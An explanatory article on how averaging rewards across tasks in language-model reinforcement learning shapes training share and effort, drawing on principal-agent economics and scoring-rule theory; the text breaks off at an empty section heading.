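# How averaging rewards across many tasks shapes where a trained model invests effort

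## What is an average reward, and what counts as effort?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers shape how it answers, and much of this phase now consists of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A single run can cover twenty or more kinds of problem, from contest programming to handling harmful requests, and developers usually aim for the highest average reward across all of them.

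An average singles out no task, so it looks neutral. Whether it is neutral in practice depends on how the training program uses rewards to change the model, and on what we mean by effort on a task.

### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes an answer, picking each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt usually comes out differently. Each attempt is called a rollout. For a short question, a rollout is some reasoning and a final answer, while for a software agent it can run to many turns of commands, file edits and test runs.

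A grader then turns the rollout into a number, the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small coding model from JetBrains, lists a typical set of graders: a sandbox that runs unit tests on code, a checker that compares mathematical answers symbolically and numerically, and a second language model that judges free-form text. Some rewards are all-or-nothing, while others give partial credit. In Mellum 2's own collection of coding tasks, for example, the reward is the fraction of tests that pass.

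The last step is the update. For each rollout, the training program works out which small change to the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) would make that rollout more probable. It moves the parameters that way if the rollout scored well and the opposite way if it scored badly. Each score is compared with a baseline for its prompt, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model nearly always solves. A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below that baseline, and it sets the direction and strength of the change.

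Algorithms differ in how they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, trains an extra component to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that component and instead samples several rollouts on the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the method with a model that attempts one mathematics problem eight times. Suppose the grader marks two of the eight answers right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards differ from one another, is about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each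 wrong answer one of about −0.58. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the formula is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The program multiplies each rollout's direction of change by its advantage and averages the results over the group. This makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

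Versions used in practice usually cap how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer, and many also penalize drift from a reference copy of the model. Developers also vary the formula. Mellum 2's, for example, omits the division by the standard deviation. Real batches are much larger than one group of eight. DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. Mellum 2's training used 256 prompts per step, also with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts.

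### Averaging over tasks

Here, a task is a family of prompts that share a kind of problem and a way of grading. NVIDIA used to train its models on different tasks in separate stages, then switched to training on all of them simultaneously, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). One reason, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), is that training on one environment (NVIDIA's word for a set of prompts with its grader) caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all of them together gave stable gains. That model's main reinforcement learning stage covered 21 environments. Two of the added environments concerned safety, one aimed at needless refusals and the other at attempts to talk the model out of its rules.

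With several tasks in play, the developer needs one quantity to maximise. Number the tasks from 1 to K, and let J_k stand for the expected reward on task k, meaning the reward the model would earn on average over that task's prompts and over the randomness in its own answers. The average reward is:

J = (1/K) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K)

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a standard objective for language models, with a penalty inside each J_k for deviating from a reference model. The formula predates its use on language models. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) gives it as the standard objective for training one agent on many simulated control tasks.

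A training program can optimise J without computing it directly, by sampling tasks uniformly. Suppose that for each place in a batch the program picks one of the K tasks at random, each with probability 1/K, then picks a prompt from that task and has the model produce a rollout. A rollout from task k has expected reward Jₖ, and each task is equally likely, so the expected reward across tasks is their average, J. The expected update is likewise the average of the expected updates for the individual tasks, because the gradient of a sum (the direction in which the sum rises fastest) is the sum of the gradients. Uniform sampling optimises the average reward only in expectation, since any single batch will contain somewhat more of one task and less of another.

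*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case. If task k comes up with probability w_k, the expected update is the sum of w_k × g_k, where g_k is the average update from task k's prompts. Uniform sampling sets every w_k to 1/K. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective, although subtracting the group's mean does not, so g_k under GRPO is no longer the plain gradient of J_k.

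The shares w_k are the mixture weights. A developer can apply them through sampling, by drawing one task twice as often as another, or through the loss, by drawing both equally often and counting one of them double. The formula that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives for a later training stage fits either method. The expected update is the same both ways, but the amount of data from each task differs. Corrado and colleagues point out that with uniform sampling and a reweighted loss, a hard task still gets no more experience than an easy one.

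Real mixtures are rarely uniform. Mellum 2's training set for its version without long reasoning holds 260,500 prompts, of which 23% are mathematics, 22% code, 19% instruction following, 14% tool use, 13% reasoning puzzles and 9% knowledge questions. The developers kept the knowledge share small because they had seen that too many multiple-choice questions could harm instruction following. If training draws evenly from that pool, the percentages are the mixture weights, and one extra point of accuracy on mathematics makes up for a loss of about 2.7 points on knowledge.

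Others set the shares batch by batch. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a fixed ratio of samples across domains in every batch. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from NVIDIA, covers a later stage in which one model learns from several specialised teacher models. The developers sent 35% of prompts to the teacher for agentic work, 25% to the one for reasoning, 20% to the one for alignment, 15% to the one for using tools on images, and the last 5% to a frozen copy of the model itself. Yu and colleagues write that most training pipelines rely on fixed or hand-designed mixtures. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that with more environments, each domain contributes only a few samples per batch, which dilutes its signal and makes balancing harder.

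Even equal weights depend on a decision about what counts as one task. Mellum 2's mathematics prompts come in three styles: without tools, with a calculator, and with code execution. If mathematics counts as one of six domains, equal weights give it a sixth of the mixture, but if each style counts as a separate task, it gets three-eighths.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose one model has accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tasks, and another has 0.6 on each. Both average 0.6, so they score equally on the objective, but a user who needs the third task would prefer the second model. Worst-task accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever task the model does worst, shows the difference, since it is 0 for the first model and 0.6 for the second.

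Raising any J_k by 0.1 raises J by 0.1/K, whether the task climbs from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. The formula gives no extra weight to neglected tasks, so if the first two tasks are easier to improve, improving them is the quickest way to raise the average. Ramesh and colleagues' main complaint about the average is that it allows strong gains on some tasks to compensate for serious underperformance on others. Corrado and colleagues say much the same about their control tasks.

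Averaging permits such an outcome but does not by itself cause it. If one set of parameters could do as well as possible on every task at once, it would be optimal for any mixture with positive weights, and the choice of weights would affect only how training reaches it. Maximizing the average requires trading tasks off against each other when model capacity, training time, or the number of rollouts the developer can pay for is limited, or when tasks conflict, so that an update that helps one harms another.

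An average also treats equal rewards on different tasks as equally good. A program that passes half its tests earns 0.5, and a model that answers half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly also earns 0.5 on average. But the half-working program may be useless to the person who asked for it.

### Two meanings of effort

"Effort" can mean a quantity that belongs to the training run or one that belongs to the finished model. The claim that training on an average reward makes a model "put more effort" into some tasks than others conflates the two.

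Training share is the fraction of the model's total update that comes from a given task. It can differ from the task's mixture weight, because w_k sets how often the task comes up and g_k sets how far it moves the model each time. Researchers measure training share by computing the gradient from each task's prompts separately and comparing the sizes. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, did this while drawing every task with equal probability, and found that some tasks produced far larger gradients than others. Any single percentage is an approximation, because gradients that point in opposing directions partly cancel. Yu and colleagues instead use the average size of a task's advantages, which takes less compute. Wu and colleagues found that this measure follows gradient size reasonably well within one task but can't be used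 to compare tasks.

Working effort is how much a trained model reasons and checks its work when it runs, how long it persists, and how completely it does the task. The simplest measure is the number of tokens. For agents, one can also count calls to the model, verification steps and completed parts of the job. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used several of these measures on eight current models that let the user choose a reasoning-effort level, changing only that level while holding the tasks and prompts fixed. An agent that skips a step may be unable to do it, so comparing the same model at different effort levels comes closer to separating effort from ability.

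On software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, higher effort raised the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Agents also checked their work more. Sun and colleagues had a language model label each step of the agents' work, then counted the steps that planned a check, ran one or confirmed an expected result. For Claude Sonnet 5 on a set of terminal tasks, the average count rose from 6.6 at the lowest setting to 12.3 at the highest examined on tasks it passed at both, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

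The number of reasoning tokens alone can be a misleading measure of effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and cost more than four times as much. More work also doesn't reliably bring more success. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at one setting and 73 at the next one up, though each task ran only once per setting, so the gap may be due to chance.

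Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, give further evidence against using token counts to measure effort. Across eight model variants and four sets of mathematics and science questions, longer answers went with lower accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.59. However, for one model at its low reasoning setting, longer answers went with higher accuracy on three of the four sets. As an alternative, they measure the proportion of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in the last layers of the computation that produces the token. This proportion had an average correlation of +0.69 with accuracy. Computing it requires access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have when they can reach a model only through a company's service.

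Training can change a model's working effort without rewarding effort itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the *DeepSeek-R1* report, earned reward only for correct answers and the required format. Over training, its responses grew steadily longer and included more reflection and more attempts at alternatives, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. *Nemotron 3 Super* has a low-effort mode, in which the reward depends on the number of tokens as well as on correctness. Prompts in this mode made up 2% of the reinforcement learning mixture at first and 1% later, so a small part of training went into teaching the model to use fewer tokens. Similarly, when Mellum 2's quick-answer model began to fill its replies with "wait" and "hmm", its developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained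 many such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout had 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Conversely, a task that the model has mastered may contribute almost nothing to the update and still get long, careful answers.

Equal mixture weights therefore determine how often each task comes up, but not how much each task changes the model or how thoroughly the trained model works on it, so an average that looks neutral can still favour some tasks over others.

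## Why does a worker paid on an average neglect some tasks?

Economists studied why workers divide their effort unevenly long before anyone trained a language model on many tasks. In their models, a principal sets the pay, and an agent decides how hard to work and on what. The principal sees results but not effort, so pay can depend only on results. With a single task, the main difficulty is that results depend partly on luck. Tying more of the agent's pay to results makes the agent work harder, but it also makes the pay less certain, so an agent who dislikes risk will want more money in return.

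In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an agent with several tasks, so pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Their main example is a dispute over bonuses for teachers whose students do well on tests. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected bonuses to make teachers drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

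### When one task has no measure

In the model, the agent chooses an amount of effort tᵢ for each task i. The efforts bring the principal a benefit B(t) and cost the agent C(t). In the simplest version, the principal sees a signal xᵢ for each task, which is the effort plus random noise, and pays a fixed wage b plus a rate aᵢ for each unit of the signal:

w = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

The agent values this contract at the expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a premium for risk:

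b + a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ − C(t) − ½ r Var(w)

Here r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and Var(w) is the variance of the pay. The principal picks the rates that maximise the joint gain, B(t) − C(t) − ½ r Var(w), knowing that the agent will respond in its own interest. The fixed wage b does not appear in the joint gain because it only divides that gain between the principal and the agent.

An agent who works on every task raises effort on each one until the next unit costs as much as it pays, so aᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on task i. If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and their noise is independent, the principal can set each rate separately:

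aᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

Bᵢ is the value of an extra unit of effort, σᵢ² is the variance of the noise, and Cᵢᵢ is how fast the marginal cost rises. The best rate for a task is lower when its results are noisy, but it doesn't depend on the other tasks.

That changes when tasks compete for the agent's time. Suppose the school can test basic skills (task 1) but has no measure of higher-order thinking (task 2). The best rate for test results is then:

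a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r σ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

C₁₂ measures how much the marginal cost of effort on one skill rises with effort on the other. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from thinking skills, and the numerator subtracts the value of what students lose. Suppose the test has no noise, an extra unit of effort on either skill is worth 1 to the school, and C₂₂ is 1. If C₁₂ is 0, the best rate is 1, the full value of the effort. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If C₁₂ stays at 0.5 but effort on thinking skills is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the school would do best to penalise high scores. But a teacher can easily lower scores on purpose, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that in such cases the best policy can be to pay nothing for scores, even if the test is perfectly reliable.

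The formula applies only if teachers do some of the unrewarded work willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, and their sharpest result depends on it. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A job with none of these is worthless to the homeowner. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain amount and cares only about total effort. On a fixed wage, the contractor will put in that amount and is willing to divide it as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

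More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every task that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak incentives, even if the two are equally good at everything.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the theory but doesn't prove it. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees, who also gain if their restaurant's long-term value rises, kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, which would make sense if sales bonuses led them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard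 to measure, but Holmstrom and Milgrom give two different explanations for this.

### An average over two graded tasks

The teachers in the model neglect a skill because no test covers it. A worker can also neglect a task that the principal grades perfectly, if effort achieves more on other tasks.

Suppose a worker has one unit of effort to split between two tasks. Effort e₁ on the first gives a 0.9√e₁ chance of success, and effort e₂ on the second gives a 0.3√e₂ chance. The square roots mean that each further bit of effort helps less than the one before. The principal counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0 and pays the average, so expected pay is:

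½ (0.9√e₁ + 0.3√e₂), with e₁ + e₂ = 1

The worker earns most when a little more effort would add the same amount on either task, which happens when 0.9/√e₁ = 0.3/√e₂. Then √e₁ is three times √e₂, so the best split is 90/10. The worker puts nine times as much effort into the first task because effort there achieves three times as much, even though the two tasks have equal weights.

| Split of effort | Success on task 1 | Success on task 2 | Average | Success on both |
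|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.854 | 0.095 | 0.474 | 0.081 |
| 50/50 | 0.636 | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.135 |
| 10/90 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.081 |

(The last column assumes that, for a given split, success on one task is independent of success on the other.)

Whether the 90/10 split is a problem depends on what the principal wants. If each success is worth the same regardless of the other task, the principal wants 90/10 too. Zuo (2024), in *Principal-Agent Multitasking*, analyzes the case where the tasks' benefits simply add up like this. If multiplying all efforts by some factor multiplies the agent's cost by that factor to the power k, the paper proves that the best linear contract sets each task's pay rate at its value divided by k. With quadratic costs, k is 2, so each rate is half the task's value. Adjusting the rates to protect a neglected task would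 make the principal worse off. Neglect hurts a principal who needs the tasks together, as a homeowner needs both the wiring and the plumbing to work.

Schools offer some evidence that workers put more effort into tasks that carry more weight. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) looked at state tests in the United States and found that students did better on skills that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. This is probably because teachers concentrated on those skills, though the finding is about students' scores rather than teachers' time.

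### When neglect becomes total

The second task in the example always gets some effort, because the first small amount has a very steep return. Many real tasks have no such early return, since a worker may have to learn a tool or read a long file before any effort improves the result.

Suppose the second task's chance of success stays at 0 until the worker has put an amount m of effort into it, and is 0.3√(e₂ − m) after that. The best plan that includes both tasks has an expected pay of ½√(0.9(1 − m)), compared with 0.45 for ignoring the second task, so working on both is better only if m is below 0.1. As m rises past 0.1, the second task's share of the effort drops from 19% to zero. The 19% is higher than the share before because it includes the initial amount m.

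The principal can face a similar jump. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an agent who dislikes even the first bit of work, so the marginal cost at zero effort, C′(0), is positive. To get any effort, the principal must set a pay rate above C′(0), which brings a risk premium of at least ½ r C′(0)² σ², however little the agent then works. Rewarding a task therefore has a fixed cost, and it may be better not to reward a minor task at all.

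Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study this concentration of effort more generally, including cases such as a manager who oversees several projects. In their model, the agent's payoff curves upward at low effort and flattens at high effort, so a little work on a project may not be worthwhile even when a lot would be. They find that agents can concentrate too much effort on some tasks and take too little risk as a result. They also find that the best contracts are generally "fragile", in that a small change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse. The jump at m = 0.1 is a simple example. A principal who watches effort shift gradually may get no warning before effort on a task drops to zero.

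### Paying only for success on both

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study tasks that compete for the agent's effort but that the principal needs together. They conclude that pay must make the agent see the tasks as complements too, so that success on one makes success on the other more valuable. Large rewards should come only from success on several tasks. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009) explain in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* that each task in MacDonald and Marx's model either succeeds or fails, so a contract for two tasks has at most four different payments. The more the principal needs both tasks, the more of the reward should go to the outcome where both succeed.

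In the two-task example, a worker who earns a bonus only for succeeding on both tasks has a 0.27√(e₁e₂) chance of getting it. This chance is highest at a 50/50 split, where it is 0.135, compared with 0.081 at the split that maximises the average. The gap in ability no longer affects the split, because 0.9 and 0.3 are multiplied together and scale the chance equally at every split. However, at 50/50 the worker still succeeds on the first task three times as often as on the second. Joint pay also prevents effort on the second task from suddenly dropping to zero. If the first 0.2 of effort on that task achieves nothing, the worker puts 0.4 into the first task and 0.6 into the second.

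MacDonald and Marx also find that the best pay is typically "nonmonotone", meaning that more success does not always bring more pay. A worker who succeeds on one task can earn less than one who fails on both. The example suggests a reason. A worker who splits effort 50/50 fails on both tasks 29% of the time, compared with 13% for one who splits it 90/10. Success on the first task alone happens 50% of the time with the even split and 77% with the uneven one. A single success therefore suggests that the worker specialised, while a double failure suggests balanced work and bad luck. This inference is weaker if the worker could also do nothing, since idleness also produces double failures.

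Joint pay has drawbacks too. At 50/50, the bonus would have to be about 3.5 to give the same expected pay as the average does at 90/10, and the worker would get nothing 86.5% of the time. A risk-averse worker would want extra pay for taking that risk. A worker with no chance of succeeding at the second task would have no reason to work on the first. Theorists who study scoring rules have compared joint rewards with other ways of combining results.

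### Hiding the weights

Another approach is to hide from the agent which task will count. Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know what their examination would cover, so that they would have to study everything. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes a modern case, in which *U.S. News* ranked law schools by a published weighted average: 40% for perceived quality, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for faculty resources. Schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates. The magazine later indicated that it would reveal less about its method.

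Ederer and colleagues study when secrecy helps, starting with an agent who finds one of two tasks slightly easier and a principal who doesn't know which. An hour on the harder task takes λ times as much effort as an hour on the easier one, and further hours on either task don't become less productive. If the contract pays both tasks equally, the agent puts all their effort into the easier one, even if λ is only just above 1. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would fix this if the principal knew which task it was. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because a contract that pays extra for task 2 is most attractive to agents who already find task 2 easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that the principal can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks if the contracts are linear and the agent knows their terms.

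They then let the principal choose the weights at random. With probability one half, task 1 earns a rate β per unit of measured performance and task 2 earns kβ, where k is less than 1. Otherwise the rates are the other way round. The agent knows all this but must choose efforts before learning the outcome. If k is 0, so that only the chosen task counts, and the agent works on both tasks, then the gap between the two efforts is:

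(effort on the easier task) − (effort on the harder task) = ln(λ) / (rβ)

The gap in effort between the two tasks shrinks as r, the agent's dislike of risk, grows. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, an agent with r = 5 puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. At r = 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about r = 0.4, the agent puts no effort into the harder task.

A risk-averse agent splits effort between the tasks as insurance. Working only on task 1 pays well if the principal picks task 1 and badly if the principal picks task 2, and extra money is worth more to this agent in the bad case. A risk-neutral agent values an extra dollar equally in both cases and cares only about expected pay. Each task earns β half the time and kβ the other half, or β(1 + k)/2 on average. The risk-neutral agent therefore works only on the easier task, as under a known contract with equal weights.

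Even with risk-averse agents, randomising is worthwhile only in some conditions. Ederer and colleagues show that a suitable known contract is better than random weights if the principal knows which task is easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal's need for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between tasks. In each case, the known contract gets the same total effort with less risk for the agent. Random weights do better in some settings where the principal strongly needs balance, such as when the agent's preference is slight but hidden.

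The insurance motive also disappears when tasks can only succeed or fail. If the principal picks one of the two tasks at random and pays a bonus for success on it, the worker gets the bonus with probability ½(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success on each task. There are only two possible incomes, so even a very cautious worker wants to make the bonus as likely as possible. In the earlier example, that again means a 90/10 split. Ederer and colleagues make the same point about MacDonald and Marx's model, where randomising would not balance effort because effort changes the probability of a good result rather than its size.

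The incentive changes if the principal can see the results first and then apply whichever of the two formulas costs less. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014) consider this case in an earlier version of *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. The weights then depend on the results, so pay is no longer based on a random average. The more an agent concentrates on one task, the less likely that task is to get the higher rate. With k = 0, the principal pays for the worse of the two results. If tasks can only succeed or fail, this means paying only when both succeed. Ederer and colleagues note that this kind of discretion could produce MacDonald and Marx's best outcome.

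When a test covers only part of the work, keeping that part secret can still be better than announcing it. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams to police on the roads. With many police or heavy fines, hiding their locations makes drivers obey the law everywhere. With few police, announcing their locations works better because it at least stops speeding on those roads. By the same logic, students who find learning difficult may learn more if they know what the exam will cover. In the two-task example, a worker who knows that only the first task counts would ignore the second, while a worker who doesn't know would give it a tenth of the effort, but that is the same share it gets under the plain average.

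A learner that maximises expected reward acts like a risk-neutral agent. Grading one task at random, like sampling tasks uniformly, leaves the expected reward equal to the average over all tasks, so the same behaviour is optimal as when the training program grades every task. Random grading makes individual updates noisier but gives the learner no reason to balance its effort. Hiding the task weights doesn't give it a reason either, as long as the program draws them independently of the results.

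## Which ways of combining scores draw out more effort?

If hiding the weights doesn't stop an agent from neglecting some tasks, the principal can still change how the separate scores combine into one reward. The most detailed findings on this come from research on scoring rules, formulas that score an agent's reports against the true answers.

Much of this work started from a teaching problem. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) wanted students to review one another's homework carefully, because careful reviewing teaches the material. Each student predicts the marks course staff would give a piece of homework on several criteria, and the scoring rule compares these predictions with the staff's marks. The standard rules gave students too little reason to read the homework.

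Theorists usually require a scoring rule to be proper, meaning that a student can never expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that a proof is correct. If the score were the probability the student gave to the true outcome, the student would do best to report 100%. The quadratic rule, a common proper rule, gives a score of 1 − (θ − r)², where r is the reported probability and θ is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Under this rule, the student's expected score is highest at r = 0.7.

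A proper rule makes reports honest, but not informed. A student who never opened the homework can honestly report the class average. Li and colleagues therefore look for the proper rule with the largest gain from effort:

gain = (expected score after making the effort) − (expected score without it)

All scores must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the teacher could increase the gain without limit by scaling up every score. A student makes the effort if the gain exceeds the burden of the work, measured in the same points.

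### Scoring one question

Suppose a student thinks a proof is equally likely to be right or wrong, and reading it would change their estimate of the chance that it's right to either 60% or 40%. Under the quadratic rule, reading raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.76, a gain of 0.01. A simpler rule asks for a yes or no and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that rule, reading raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that no proper rule for a single question gives a larger gain in this case. More generally, if the best rule has a gain of g, the quadratic rule's gain can be as low as g².

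The best rule changes when one answer is more common. Suppose 80% of proofs are correct. A student who says that a proof contains a mistake then gets 1 if it does and 0.375 if it doesn't. A student who says that the proof is correct gets 0.625 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Without reading the proof, a student expects 0.5 from either answer. Finding a mistake adds 0.5 to that, while confirming that a proof is correct adds only 0.125, so the less common result earns a larger gain. To set these scores, the teacher needs to know only how often proofs are correct, which they can estimate from past marks.

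### Ten questions and one decision to work

Now suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about the homework, and a student who doesn't know an answer thinks yes and no are equally likely. Reading the homework reveals each answer with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and otherwise gives no information about that question. On each question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" ½.

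If the teacher averages the ten scores, a student who doesn't read expects 0.5. A student who reads expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on each question, so reading raises the expected average by 0.05.

Suppose instead that only one question counts, and the student picks it after reading. The chance of knowing at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The student scores 1 by picking a question they know, or ½ if they know none. The expected score is 0.826, a gain of 0.326, which is about 6.5 times the gain from averaging.

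Averaging is poor at drawing out effort because most of the score range is reachable only through results that almost never happen. A student who learns three answers is already lucky but scores only 0.65, and the chance of learning all ten is one in ten billion. If the student can pick the question, learning just one answer is enough for full marks, and effort often achieves that.

The difference grows with the number of questions. With n questions and a 1/n chance of learning each answer, the gains are:

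- average: 1/(2n)
- chosen question: ½ (1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ)

The gain from averaging shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the gain from the chosen question never falls below 0.316. With 100 questions, the chosen question gives 63 times as much incentive as averaging does. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from scoring each question separately grows in proportion to n.

Li and colleagues also prove that scoring only the question the student picks always achieves at least one eighth of the largest gain possible under any rule that asks for one expected value per question. This holds even if the answers are related to one another or some are much more common than others. In the ten-question example, it is the best such rule. They liken their finding to a result by Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), who showed that linking independent decisions can improve incentives. Here,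 the questions are linked because the score for one depends on what the student reports about the others.

The gain depends on who picks the question. If the teacher marks one at random, the gain is again only 0.05, because random marking amounts to averaging here too, as Li and colleagues point out.

All of this assumes that the student makes one decision, whether to read, that covers every question. If each question needs its own work, letting the student choose can cause the neglect the teacher wants to avoid. Suppose that working on a question always reveals its answer. Under the chosen-question rule, work on one question raises the score from 0.5 to 1, and work on the other nine adds nothing. Under the average, work on each question adds 0.05.

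### When each task needs its own effort

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies a student who decides separately whether to work on each task. Each task has a value to the teacher, a cost c to the student, and a probability p that work reveals the answer. The total score still can't exceed 1. The teacher chooses which tasks to recommend and a scoring rule to maximize the total value of the tasks the student works on.

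If the teacher could watch the student work, full marks for finishing the recommended tasks would be enough, as long as their total cost was no more than 1. When the teacher can't watch, the student can guess. Suppose a right answer on a single task scores B and a wrong answer 0. A guess earns B/2 on average. A student who works earns B with probability p and otherwise guesses, which comes to B/2 + pB/2. The gain is pB/2, so the student works only if:

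B ≥ 2c/p

With c = 0.025 and p = 0.1, getting the student to work on one task takes a score of 0.5, which is 20 times the effort involved. If the teacher scores tasks separately, the total of 1 is enough for only two tasks. A teacher who could observe effort would get the student to work on 40.

Hartline and colleagues give two rules that get a student to work on more tasks. Their threshold rule gives full marks for reaching a set number of right answers. When the threshold is one, a student scores 1 for giving at least one answer and making no mistakes, ½ for giving no answers, and 0 for any mistake. Work on a task now raises the score only if none of the student's other tasks has produced an answer. With seven tasks of the kind above, the gain from each is 0.05 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.027, which is just above the cost. With eight, the gain drops to 0.024 and the student no longer works on all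 of them. The student therefore works on seven tasks under this rule, compared with two under separate scores.

The truncated sum is better when there are many tasks that each take little effort. The teacher makes each task worth more than its share of the total, adds up the scores, subtracts a fixed amount, and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For example, with 100 questions, p = 0.1 and c = 0.002, the teacher could give 1/16 for a right answer, 1/32 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, then subtract 2.625 from the total. A student who does no work and answers "I don't know" to every question scores 0.5. A student who works on every question learns about ten answers and, by answering "I don't know" to the rest, scores about 0.81.

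Each question in this example adds about 0.003 to the expected score, compared with 0.0005 under the plain average, so the student works on all 100. The student would work on only 31 of these questions under the threshold rule, and on 25 under separate scores. The upper cut-off rarely matters, because a student who works on everything has only about a 2% chance of learning more than 16 answers. With so many questions, the number of answers learned is usually close to its average, so the teacher can stretch the part of the scale where scores usually fall.

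In their proof, Hartline and colleagues use the truncated sum for tasks where 2c/p is less than 1/11 of the maximum score. For tasks that need a larger share, they use the threshold rule or, if one task would need nearly the whole score and has a good chance of success, recommend only the most valuable task. The better of the two rules always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible value. This guarantee is very weak for any particular class, but unlike the guarantee for averaging in Li and colleagues' setting, it doesn't weaken as the number of tasks grows. Finding the exact best rule is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly for every large set of tasks. A similar guarantee, of 1/561, holds for students who work on one task at a time and can stop when they like.

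The teacher also has to select tasks differently under each rule. For the truncated sum, the teacher ranks tasks by value divided by cost and adds them until their total cost reaches a limit. For the threshold rule, the teacher ranks them by value divided by p, which favours tasks where work is less likely to succeed, because an answer on one task removes the incentive to work on the others. If the teacher added a task with p = 0.9 to the seven above, the gain from each of the seven would fall by 90%.

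Both rules are designed to maximize total value, not to balance effort across tasks. They may therefore leave out a task that adds little value for the effort it takes, and the student then has no reason to work on it.

### Where to put the threshold

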